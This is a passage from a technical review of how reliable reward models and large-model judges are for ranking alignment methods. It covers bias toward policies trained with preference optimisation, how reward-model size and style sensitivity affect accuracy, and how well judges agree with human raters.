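High correlations like these are easier to get than they look. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports that automatic rankings by large-model judges reach a correlation of about 95 with Chatbot Arena, and that the choice of prompts affects the figure. The 20 models in Frick and colleagues' benchmark ranged from a 7-billion-parameter chat model to the best commercial systems of the time. An evaluator can rank such a mixed group well and still fail to order two models of similar quality, such as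 policies trained from the same starting model with PPO and DPO. The correlation over a set of such policies would be more useful, but collecting enough human votes to rank them reliably is expensive.

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing votes by constructing policies whose order they already know. They train a policy to imitate the rejected behaviour in a preference dataset, then improve it step by step until it matches the preferred behaviour. A reward model's score is the Spearman correlation between this known order and its ranking of the policies. The idea fits the purpose well, but the guarantee that each step improves the policy assumes that all the preferred examples come from one optimal expert. In language data, the preferred response is often just the less bad of two. The researchers tested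 the method on grid worlds and control tasks, not on language models.

### Reward models that overvalue particular policies

Systematic error matters most if it favours policies trained with a particular kind of method, and there is evidence that it does. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score answers from 24 policies to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. It compared the average scores with the policies' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, which summarise human votes in a single number. The two agreed well overall, but some policies, all trained with preference optimisation, scored far too high.

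The clearest example is a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO. It had an Elo rating of 1216, against 1272 for GPT-4o mini. The Elo formula turns that gap into an expected win rate:

1 / (1 + 10^((1272 − 1216)/400)) = 42%

Zhu and colleagues measure the mismatch between a reward model and the votes by taking the difference between the model's average predicted win rate and the expected win rate, then dividing it by the expected win rate or the expected loss rate, whichever is larger. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model had a mismatch of 0.639. Multiplying that by the expected loss rate of 0.58 gives a difference of 37 percentage points, so the model predicted that the SimPO policy would win about 79% of the time, compared with the expected 42%. The other four reward models had mismatches between 0.16 and 0.55.

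The original Gemma 2 9B, without SimPO, had a mismatch of only 0.155 against GPT-4o mini. When Zhu and colleagues compared the SimPO policy directly with the original, the mismatch was 0.582. Much of SimPO's apparent gain was therefore in the reward model's scores and not in voters' preferences. Using this reward model to compare SimPO with a method that changed the policy's style less would have badly biased the comparison toward SimPO.

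The researchers also scored all 228 models with answers in the AlpacaEval dataset. Preference-optimised policies of around 7 billion parameters ranked in the top 60, alongside or above much larger commercial models. This suggests that reward models overvalue a whole class of policies, possibly because those policies learned from similar preference data or with similar methods. Zhou and colleagues noticed a related problem while building *RMB*. Reward models tended to favour a specific model, so the team decided not to pool answers from several large models in one of their tests.

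Some of the mismatch may come from the choice of prompts, since the Elo ratings reflect the questions that Arena users ask and the SimPO policy may be better on others. But a gap of 37 points is hard to explain this way. AlpacaEval's large-model judge also put the SimPO policy far ahead of GPT-4o mini, with a length-adjusted win rate of 72.4% against 50.7%. A researcher who used this judge to check the reward model would have found that they agreed, even though both contradicted the Arena voters.

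Formatting seems to explain part of the bias. In the pairs that Skywork's reward model labelled, the preferred responses contained 357 emojis and the rejected ones 150. To correct the bias, Zhu and colleagues subtracted a constant from the SimPO policy's scores, chosen so that its average predicted win rate matched the votes. They relabelled the pairs with the adjusted scores and trained the reward model on them. The mismatch fell from 0.639 to 0.03, and accuracy on another benchmark, RM-Bench, rose from 69.9% to 71.5%. Training on 55,000 real Arena votes instead left the mismatch at 0.459 and lowered accuracy to 60.4%. Adding human data doesn't remove a bias towards particular policies if few of the votes involve those policies.

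The correction also improved the reward model's judgments of two policies that the researchers hadn't used to fit the correction, so it isn't limited to SimPO. But it requires a policy with a known human rating. For a new alignment method, nobody knows in advance how much to lower its policies' scores.

### A good evaluator can be a poor training signal

Frick and colleagues tested whether the reward model that ranks policies best also trains the best policy. They compared nine reward models, using 16 responses sampled from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they took its top-ranked response as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from its ranking. They then used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs and collected 12,190 votes on the nine policies in Chatbot Arena.

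The policy trained with Athene 70B had the highest rating, 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Skywork 27B, which ranked the 20 models better than any other reward model in the benchmark, produced a policy rated 1173, no better than the untrained model. InternLM2 7B was a much weaker evaluator, with a correlation of 76.1, but its policy reached 1204. The 31-point gap means people would prefer the InternLM2 policy to the Skywork one about 54% of the time. Across the nine reward models, the Spearman correlation from the ranking test was almost unrelated to the rating of the trained policy.

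Pairwise accuracy was a better guide, and Frick and colleagues conclude that it is the best single predictor. This makes sense because DPO learns from individual pairs, all written by the same model. A reward model that misjudges many pairs produces many wrong training examples, even if its mistakes would cancel out in a ranking of 20 different models. A reward model can also do well on the ranking test by telling a strong model's answers from a weak one's, which doesn't help it choose among 16 answers from the same model.

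The evidence for accuracy is weaker than it seems, however. The correlation between the nine reward models' accuracy and their policies' ratings is about 0.7, but it drops to about 0.3 without the two Athene models, which several of the paper's researchers had also helped develop. The experiment used only one starting model and one training method, so another combination could produce a different order.

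Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* why even perfect accuracy may not be enough for reinforcement learning. PPO and similar methods learn from differences between scores, so they learn slowly when a policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, even if the scores rank those responses perfectly. The paper measures these differences with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. It proves that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit on the training time is 10 times longer.

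They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They trained the policy against five reward models that had learned from different mixtures of its own responses and other models' responses. They made another reward model by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ordered only about two thirds of the policy's responses correctly. During the first couple of passes through the data, training against one of these imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true scores directly. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect ones and could start to fall.

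The squeezed reward model would be an ideal evaluator, because every win rate computed from it would be correct. Low variance doesn't matter for best-of-n either, since picking the top response depends only on the order. A reward model's variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, different policies improved most with different reward models, so no single ranking could have identified the best reward model for each policy.

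The same error can help training and harm evaluation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses if it produces them much more often than excellent ones. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre responses a low score helps the policy move past them. If a researcher used the same reward model to compare finished policies, it would unfairly penalise those that gave mediocre responses. The paper proposes versions of pairwise accuracy that weight each mistake by the harm it does to training. They usually predict the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation can still be weak.

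Benchmark scores are most informative when the use resembles the test. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. The Spearman correlation between its ranking of reward models and their ranking in practice was only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, and two older personalised benchmarks did worse. General quality may be easier to predict than personal taste.

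Malik and colleagues used PPO to train policies with 17 reward models, starting from Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. The researchers had built these on a different version of Llama from the policy, or trained them on prompts unlike those used in PPO. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a good reward model to their own starting model, instead of downloading the top one from a leaderboard.

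That is good advice for training, but nearly the opposite applies to evaluation, because a shared starting model and similar prompts make shared errors more likely. A reward model from another family that failed in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs could still work well for comparing the finished policies, as long as its errors don't favour one of the methods.

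## How reliability changes with reward model size

A larger reward model may grade responses more accurately, and it may also hold up longer when a policy trains against it. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies were more robust during training, which is separate from grading accuracy. Nobody trains a policy against a held-out evaluator, so a small reward model's accuracy in grading finished policies matters most when comparing alignment methods.

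Small reward models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, are appealing as evaluators because they take less computation to run. A 0.6-billion-parameter model uses roughly a thirteenth of the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model to score the same text. This saving is worthwhile only if the small model still ranks the policies correctly.

### Larger evaluators separate policies more widely

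Anthropic's split-data experiment also varied the size of the evaluator. The researchers trained seven policies with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They scored each policy with seven held-out reward models, which covered the same range of sizes and had all learned from the same half of the preference data. Larger evaluators gave scores that differed more between policies, whether every policy had trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model or each had trained against one of its own size. The researchers concluded that larger reward models are much better at telling policies apart.

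Wider gaps between scores don't prove that a ranking is more accurate. Suppose a small evaluator gives three policies average scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a large one gives them 0, 1 and 2. Both rank the policies in the same order. The scores imply different rates at which raters would prefer the best policy to the worst (roughly 73% and 88%), but only human votes can show which rate is closer, and this comparison used only reward models. The wider gap also doesn't make a lead easier to detect if the large evaluator's scores for individual responses are twice as spread out.

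There is better evidence that accuracy itself rises with size, though slowly. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, this formula roughly fitted the share of test pairs that a reward model ordered correctly:

accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training comparisons. The coefficient for data is about twice the one for size, so doubling the comparisons helped as much as making the model 4.4 times larger. The trend was less regular on a dataset of summaries, where accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. Most small reward models fall in this range.

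Larger reward models also seem to be better evaluators when judged against the human votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, where InternLM2's 1.8-billion-parameter model ranked policies much less accurately than the 7-billion-parameter version.

### Public reward models against human scores

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested reward models that alignment papers of the time were using, often as evaluators and without checking their quality. The researchers took the test sets from Anthropic's preference data and asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. They kept the pairs on which it gave the same answer at least three times, and removed pairs with problems such as a preferred response that was toxic. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the resulting labels. The last column covers a test set that mixes helpfulness and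 harmlessness pairs.

| Reward model | Parameters | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 53.6% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 57.8% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 45.3% | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 73.6% | 71.4% | 72.2% |
| Beaver | 7 billion | 61.8% | 25.4% | 46.3% |
| Ziya | 7 billion | 70.5% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Starling | 7 billion | 75.8% | 79.5% | 78.2% |
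| Starling | 34 billion | 77.3% | 80.5% | 80.2% |

The two small Pythia models did little better than guessing on harmlessness, and the largest Pythia model did much better. But the four models with about 7 billion parameters range from 46% to 78% on the mixed set, a wider gap than the one between the smallest and largest models in the table. Different groups trained these models on different data, so size is not the only thing that varies.

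Beaver's 25% accuracy on helpfulness illustrates how much the training data matters. Random choice would score 50%, but Beaver picked the less helpful response three times out of four, so it was detecting helpfulness but penalizing it. Beaver comes from the Safe RLHF project, so training for safety may explain this. When Anthropic's researchers trained reward models only on harmlessness data, those models also did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness.

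The larger of the two Starling models led the smaller by only 1 point on helpfulness pairs from Anthropic's earliest models. It led by 10 points on pairs from best-of-n sampling (79.4% to 69.4%) and by 9 on pairs from RLHF policies (74.0% to 64.8%). An evaluator of alignment methods mostly scores responses like those in the last two groups. A test on easy, older responses could therefore understate how much worse a small evaluator is than a large one.

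Liu, Yi and colleagues also compared scores from two of the reward models, Starling-34B and GPT-J, with human scores. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with PPO, had annotators score its responses, and split each test set into five parts. For each part, they plotted the average human score against the average reward score. Starling-34B's averages followed the human averages reasonably well, but GPT-J's did not, so the researchers advise against using GPT-J as an evaluator.

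This is a sensible warning, but the study is weak evidence about size, partly because GPT-4 supplied the reference labels. GPT-4 disagreed with the original crowdworkers on 1,376 of the 4,851 pairs that the researchers kept in the mixed set. A reward model that reproduced the crowdworkers' choices perfectly would therefore score 72% in the table, no better than the largest Pythia model. It would score only 55% on the pairs from RLHF policies. The Starling models were trained on AI feedback, so they may have scored well partly because they share GPT-4's preferences.

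The averages over five parts are also hard to interpret. With only five points, even a correlation of 0.85 could easily arise by chance. Each part contains different prompts, so the arbitrary constant a reward model can add to each prompt's scores doesn't cancel out between parts. GPT-J could therefore fail this test and still compare two policies correctly on the same prompts. GPT-J and Starling-34B also differ in training data and base model, not only in size.

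The researchers then used Starling-34B to evaluate policies trained with PPO against four reward models, including Starling-7B. The two Starling models probably share many errors, which could give the Starling-7B policy an unfair advantage. On the mixed set, Starling-34B gave that policy an average score of −7.5, compared with −7.7 for the Pythia policy, −8.2 for Ziya and −8.5 for Beaver. Human raters gave this ranking some independent support, preferring the Starling and Pythia policies' responses to the dataset's preferred ones 80% of the time, against 58% for Ziya and 51% for Beaver. Starling-34B also scored the Pythia policy above the Starling one on helpfulness, so any bias towards the Starling policy didn't decide every comparison. The top two policies were too close for Starling-34B to separate convincingly.

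### Where small models fall behind

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to train models of different sizes on the same data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, using 26 million comparisons and base models from two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. They tested the models on several benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which measures whether a reward model prefers the correct response regardless of style. In its easy pairs, the correct response has the more elaborate style, with more detail and formatting. In normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. The last row of the table shows INF-ORM, an older 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on different data.

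| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |

The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly matches the 8-billion-parameter one on easy pairs, but on hard pairs it is 15 points behind and only slightly better than guessing. A researcher who tested both models on a benchmark where the better response usually looks better too would see almost no reason to use the larger one.

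The base model also matters. The two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same comparisons, but the one built on Llama scores 16 points higher on hard pairs, which is about as large as the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen models.

RewardBench 2 gives a more detailed picture of what the small models miss. Guessing scores 25% in every category except Ties.

| Category | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
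|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 34.0% | 48.7% | 72.9% |
| Factuality | 58.2% | 65.8% | 79.8% |
| Staying on topic | 79.4% | 88.5% | 96.4% |
| Safety | 84.4% | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| Precise instructions | 40.0% | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Mathematics | 71.6% | 72.7% | 77.0% |

The smallest model falls furthest behind on Ties, which is especially relevant to comparing methods because it tests whether equally correct answers get similar scores. The next largest gap is in factuality, while the gap in mathematics is only 5 points. None of the three models is good at checking whether answers follow precise instructions.

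Agreement with human votes depends less on size. The smallest Qwen model agreed with 65.3% of the Chatbot Arena votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, and the largest agreed with 70.6%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 67.6%, nearly the same as GPT-4o used as a judge, but it may not rank policies as well as GPT-4o did.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, found a similar division over a wider range of sizes. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using users' votes to determine which answer was better. They measured the models' loss on three kinds of test during training.

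The adversarial tests contained responses with inserted factual errors and well-written responses that were off topic or incomplete. Models of all three sizes improved steadily on these tests as they saw more data. The objective tests covered programming, mathematics, factual knowledge and instructions that a program can check. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of these six test sets. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the hardest, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The subjective tests used the preferences of Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4. More data didn't help any of the models on these tests. The smallest model was clearly the worst, but the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

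The contrast also appeared in more conventional reward models. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on about 800,000 public comparisons, without the StackExchange data. After an adjustment for style, the larger model was 2 percentage points more accurate on Arena votes (68.1% against 66.2%) and 11 points more accurate on knowledge questions (79.0% against 68.0%).

The researchers' analysis of style suggests caution about concluding that a small reward model is good enough for comparing policies on open-ended conversation. Arena users and GPT-4 tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted responses, and the reward models relied less on these features as they grew. A larger model can therefore score lower because it relies less on length and formatting than the raters did.

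To test this, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted each label from the reward model's score gap and from differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. The formula included the same style information for every reward model, so the remaining differences between them reflected other qualities. After this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the subjective tests, except where GPT-4 had supplied the labels. When the two models picked the best of 256 responses, the larger one also did clearly better on Arena-Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers. The difference was hard to see on AlpacaEval, whose results strongly favoured long answers before length correction.

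Raw agreement with human votes can therefore make a small evaluator look better than it is, as it did for the rule of always picking the longer response.

### Why small models rely on style

Small reward models are probably less reliable because they store fewer facts, so they can't check as much of what a response says. A 0.6-billion-parameter model, for example, may not have stored the facts needed to tell whether an answer about tenancy law is correct, but any model can detect that the answer is long, confident and neatly formatted. These features often accompany good answers, so a model that can't check the content reduces its training loss by relying on them.

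A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that quality and length both have a standard deviation of 1 across responses, and a correlation of 0.4. The reward model knows the length exactly, but its perception of quality contains random error with variance v. The score that best predicts true quality is then

score = (0.84 × perceived quality + 0.4v × length) / (0.84 + v)

A reward model that judges quality accurately (v = 0.25) puts a weight of 0.77 on perceived quality and 0.09 on length. For a model that judges quality much less accurately (v = 4), the weights are 0.17 and 0.33. Both models have learned the best possible weights for the information they have, so training longer on the same kind of data wouldn't help.

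Now suppose method A makes a policy's responses better by 0.5 without changing their length, and method B makes them longer by 1 without making them better. The knowledgeable model raises A's average score by 0.39 and B's by 0.09, so it correctly ranks A first. The other model raises A's by 0.09 and B's by 0.33, so it ranks B first. This mistake is systematic, so using more prompts won't average it out. It happens because method B broke the usual connection between length and quality, as training on preferences often does.

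RM-Bench can be used to estimate how much substance and style each influence a real model's choices. If each adds to the log odds of a correct choice, the log odds equal substance plus style on easy pairs and substance minus style on hard pairs. The smallest Skywork model's accuracies of 90.3% on easy pairs and 54.8% on hard pairs correspond to log odds of 2.23 and 0.19. The effect of substance is half their sum, or 1.2, and the effect of style is half their difference, or 1.0.

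| Reward model | Effect of substance | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The calculation is crude, but it predicts each model's accuracy on normal pairs, where only substance should count, to within 2 points. Style affects the smallest model's scores almost as much as correctness does. From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the effect of substance grows by about a third and the effect of style shrinks by about a quarter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model is just as sensitive to style as its Qwen counterpart, but it does better on hard pairs because it is much better at recognising the correct answer.

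This explanation does not easily account for INF-ORM, which presumably contains far more knowledge than a 0.6-billion-parameter model but gets nearly the same results. The formula suggests a possible reason. The weight on length depends on the correlation between length and quality in the training data as well as on the model's knowledge, and if that correlation were zero, the weight would be zero for any v. When the better answer in the training data nearly always looks better, training does little to make even a large model use its knowledge.

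The StackExchange experiments offer more direct support. Wang, Lin and colleagues measured how strongly each model's choices correlated with response length. The correlation tended to fall as the models grew and saw more data, although it stayed higher than the correlation between human votes and length. The models learned the easy rule of favoring longer answers early in training, when their accuracy was already 82% on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer but only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. They learned the exceptions slowly, and nearly all the later improvement came on those pairs.

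A researcher with only a small evaluator can make a similar check. If policy A beats policy B overall, but not on the prompts where their responses are similar in length and formatting, A's lead may come mostly from style.

### What better data can make up for

The strongest evidence for small reward models comes from the Skywork project that also documents their weaknesses. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks, above the previous best for an open reward model, INF-ORM's 73.8. It beat INF-ORM on five of the seven but scored well below it on RewardBench 2 (68.3 to 76.5). The 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9, about the same as GPT-4o used as a judge (70.4).

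Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the quality of their data. They collected 40 million public comparisons and had people carefully check a small part of them, using search engines and other tools. Large language models then labelled many more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the researchers discarded comparisons whose labels looked unreliable. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the initial model, while adding checked ones kept helping. An 8-billion-parameter model beat the previous best 70-billion-parameter model after training on only about 290,000 of the checked comparisons.

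How people checked the data also made a large difference. The average benchmark score rose from 71.0 by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they had guidelines for each pair and tools for checking facts and running code. This fits the explanation above, since annotators who can't verify an answer may also judge it by its appearance.

Size still matters when the training data is good. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 79.3 after learning from the same comparisons as the 1.7-billion-parameter one. A small model with excellent data can beat a large model with poor data, but a researcher choosing an evaluator today can usually get a larger version trained on the same good data. Large language models also supplied many of the Skywork labels, so a small reward model trained on them may repeat the mistakes of the large-model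 judge that a researcher uses to check it.

### What specialisation can make up for

Narrowing the task is another way to improve a small model's performance. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, built evaluators with 150 million and 400 million parameters from ModernBERT, a model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. The prompt shows two responses and ends with a sentence that says which is better, with the answer left blank. Pan trained separate versions for chat, reasoning (which includes mathematics and programming) and safety, and tested them on the original RewardBench.

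| Evaluator | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| One model for everything, 400M | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama3-SteerLM, 70B | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The reasoning specialist slightly outperformed a reward model 175 times its size. Even the 150-million-parameter specialists did better overall than the single 400-million-parameter model trained on all three tasks, but merging the specialists by averaging their weights failed. Small models seem to have trouble combining several standards. Anthropic's researchers saw a similar effect: giving harmlessness ten times its normal weight in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter reward model, but by only 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter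 one.

These results don't yet make a 400-million-parameter model a good general evaluator. The specialists see both responses together, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model scores them one at a time, so the comparison isn't quite fair, as Pan acknowledges. Judging responses in pairs also means that researchers can't reuse a response's score across comparisons. Someone also has to decide which specialist should handle each prompt. The original RewardBench is fairly easy, too. The smallest Skywork model scored 85.2% on it, close to the specialists' overall result, but 61.3% on RewardBench 2.

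The specialists' weakness in chat may have more to do with data than with size. Larger reward models usually start from language models that have already been trained to hold conversations, whereas ModernBERT has not. When Pan first trained the chat specialist on a set of conversations, its accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.9%.

CometKiwi, the 550-million-parameter translation metric that beat GPT-4o on some language pairs, is another successful specialist. Gehrmann also reports a test on SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements of summaries in several languages. The task was to decide whether the original article supported the summary. A metric trained on SEAHORSE correlated at 0.59 with the human judgements, while prompted large models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.42 to 0.50.

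That trained metric is a version of mT5-XXL, which has about 13 billion parameters, so the result shows the value of specialising but provides little evidence about small models. The metric was also trained on data from the same annotation project that supplied the test labels, so some of its lead may come from having learned how those annotators handled unclear cases. This helps a researcher who wants to match those annotators, but the advantage may not carry over to other raters.

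### A different task for small models

Small language models that haven't been trained on preferences are very poor judges. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested 13 such models, with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, on four categories of RewardBench 2. They asked the models to score each response, pick the better response in each pair, or rank all four responses. Average accuracy was 17%, 20% and 21% respectively, all below the 25% expected from guessing.

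Their alternative, FLIP, prompts the model to reconstruct the instruction from a response. The reward is the word overlap between this reconstruction and the real instruction. If someone asks which animal symbolises the United States and the response is about pandas, the model will probably produce a question about China, so the response gets a lower score. The researchers suggest that this works because small models are better at generating text than at judging it.

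FLIP raised the average to 34.5%, but most of the improvement came from staying on topic, where it scored 59.6%, compared with 27.3% for the best of the three judging methods. It scored 27.9% on factuality, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on precise instructions, all close to guessing. An answer that is on topic but wrong usually still reveals the question. The method also can't handle safety prompts in this form, because a good refusal may reveal little about the request. As an evaluator, it could favour policies that restate the question before answering, although the researchers found that such responses were fairly rare.

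Skywork's smallest reward model starts from Qwen3 0.6B, one of the 13 models in this study, so the two papers' results can be compared directly. Across the same four categories, Qwen3 0.6B averaged 16% with the best of the three judging methods and 36% with FLIP, while the Skywork reward model averaged 62%. Training on preferences therefore helps a model of this size far more than changing the question does, and FLIP is mainly useful where no suitable preference data exist.

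### Grading and training reward different qualities

Some studies of reward model size measure how good a policy becomes after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, analyses how reward model size affects the results of RLHF. Such studies help developers choose a training signal, but they are only indirect evidence about evaluators, because a reward model that grades well can train a policy badly, as Skywork 27B did in Frick and colleagues' experiment.

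Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both uses in *CodeScaler*. They trained reward models of three sizes to judge computer programs and compared them with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first two columns of the table give the average percentage of correct solutions on four programming benchmarks. The first column is for a policy trained with each reward model, and the second is for the program each reward model chose as the best of eight. The last column gives accuracy on RM-Bench.

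| Reward model | Policy trained with it | Best of eight | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler 1.7B | 35.4% | 38.2% | 78.8% |
| CodeScaler 4B | 37.2% | 39.8% | 82.9% |
| CodeScaler 8B | 38.6% | 44.2% | 84.1% |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 29.3% | 41.2% | 81.5% |

The smallest CodeScaler model graded worse than the Skywork model on both tests but trained a much better policy, so someone who judged evaluators by the policies they train would have chosen the worse grader. Part of the difference comes from safeguards used with CodeScaler, such as giving the lowest reward to any program with invalid syntax. When the researchers added the same safeguards to training with the Skywork model, its policy improved to about 32%, still below the 35.4% reached with CodeScaler.

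Within the CodeScaler family, larger models did better on every measure, but the gains varied. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 1.2 points on RM-Bench but 4.3 points when the task was to choose among eight programs from the same policy. Responses from one policy tend to resemble each other, as do responses from policies that started from the same model and were trained with different methods. A general benchmark may therefore understate how much a larger evaluator would help in comparing such responses.

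## Reward models against large-model judges and human raters

A researcher who doubts a reward model's ranking can ask a large-model judge or a group of people to compare the same responses. Researchers also usually test both the reward model and the large-model judge against human labels, so disagreement between people limits what these tests can show.

### How often people agree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The tasks differed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But the researchers and crowdworkers also had different knowledge and standards, which is probably partly why they agreed less often.

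To see how disagreement caps measured accuracy, suppose that one response in every pair is better and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 73% gives q = 0.84, so even a perfect evaluator would match only 84% of a single rater's labels. Using the majority vote of three raters would raise this cap to 93%, at three times the cost. An evaluator can also agree with raters more often than they agree with one another, either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it has learned habits that most raters share.

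Models and human raters disagree much more on some response pairs than on others. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data and averaged the gap between the models' scores for the two responses in each pair. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the average favoured the response that the crowdworker had rejected. They then had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly supported the original label, on 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero, and on 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly opposed it. GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, so this doesn't prove that the crowdworkers were wrong, but reversing the labels of the most doubtful fifth of the training data improved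 the accuracy of new reward models.

In some pairs, neither response is better. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants help planning a running routine, and the two responses are slightly different clarifying questions. Asking more raters would show which question is more popular, but neither choice would be a mistake.

Crowdworkers can show which answer ordinary users would choose, but they may miss errors that a lawyer or doctor would notice. Experts, however, are harder to rehire. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on decisions that European executives face, warns that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers. It also says that adding newer models to the benchmark becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available.

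### How a judge compares two responses

A pairwise judge prompt contains the user's request, two responses labelled A and B, the criteria for a good response, and the verdicts the judge may give. The researcher runs the prompt, swaps the responses, and runs it again. A response that wins in both orders gets a full win. If the verdict changes with the order, each response gets half a win.

Swapping the order of the responses corrects for position bias, a tendency to pick whichever response comes first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in 21 judges as part of a study with about 541,000 verdicts. The most biased judge, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position in 69% of its verdicts. If a researcher always put policy A's responses in that position, A would beat an identical policy 69% of the time. Averaging over both orders brings this back to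 50%.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, and it can't recover a verdict that position bias obscured. If A's response was better but the judge's choice followed the order, A gets only half a win, so its measured lead shrinks. Swapping the order changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness.

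### Agreement with people

On MT-Bench, the 21 judges agreed with people on between 79% and 85% of comparisons. Norman and colleagues argue that such figures flatter judges because some agreement happens by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge with the highest κ, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement rate of 84.9% but a κ of 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap. The paper puts it at about a third, since there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), and 84.9% agreement would then give a κ of 0.77. A κ of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of comparisons. The likely reason is that the 84.9% leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while κ includes them. This matters when two methods produce similar policies, as RRHF and PPO did, because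 ties are then common.

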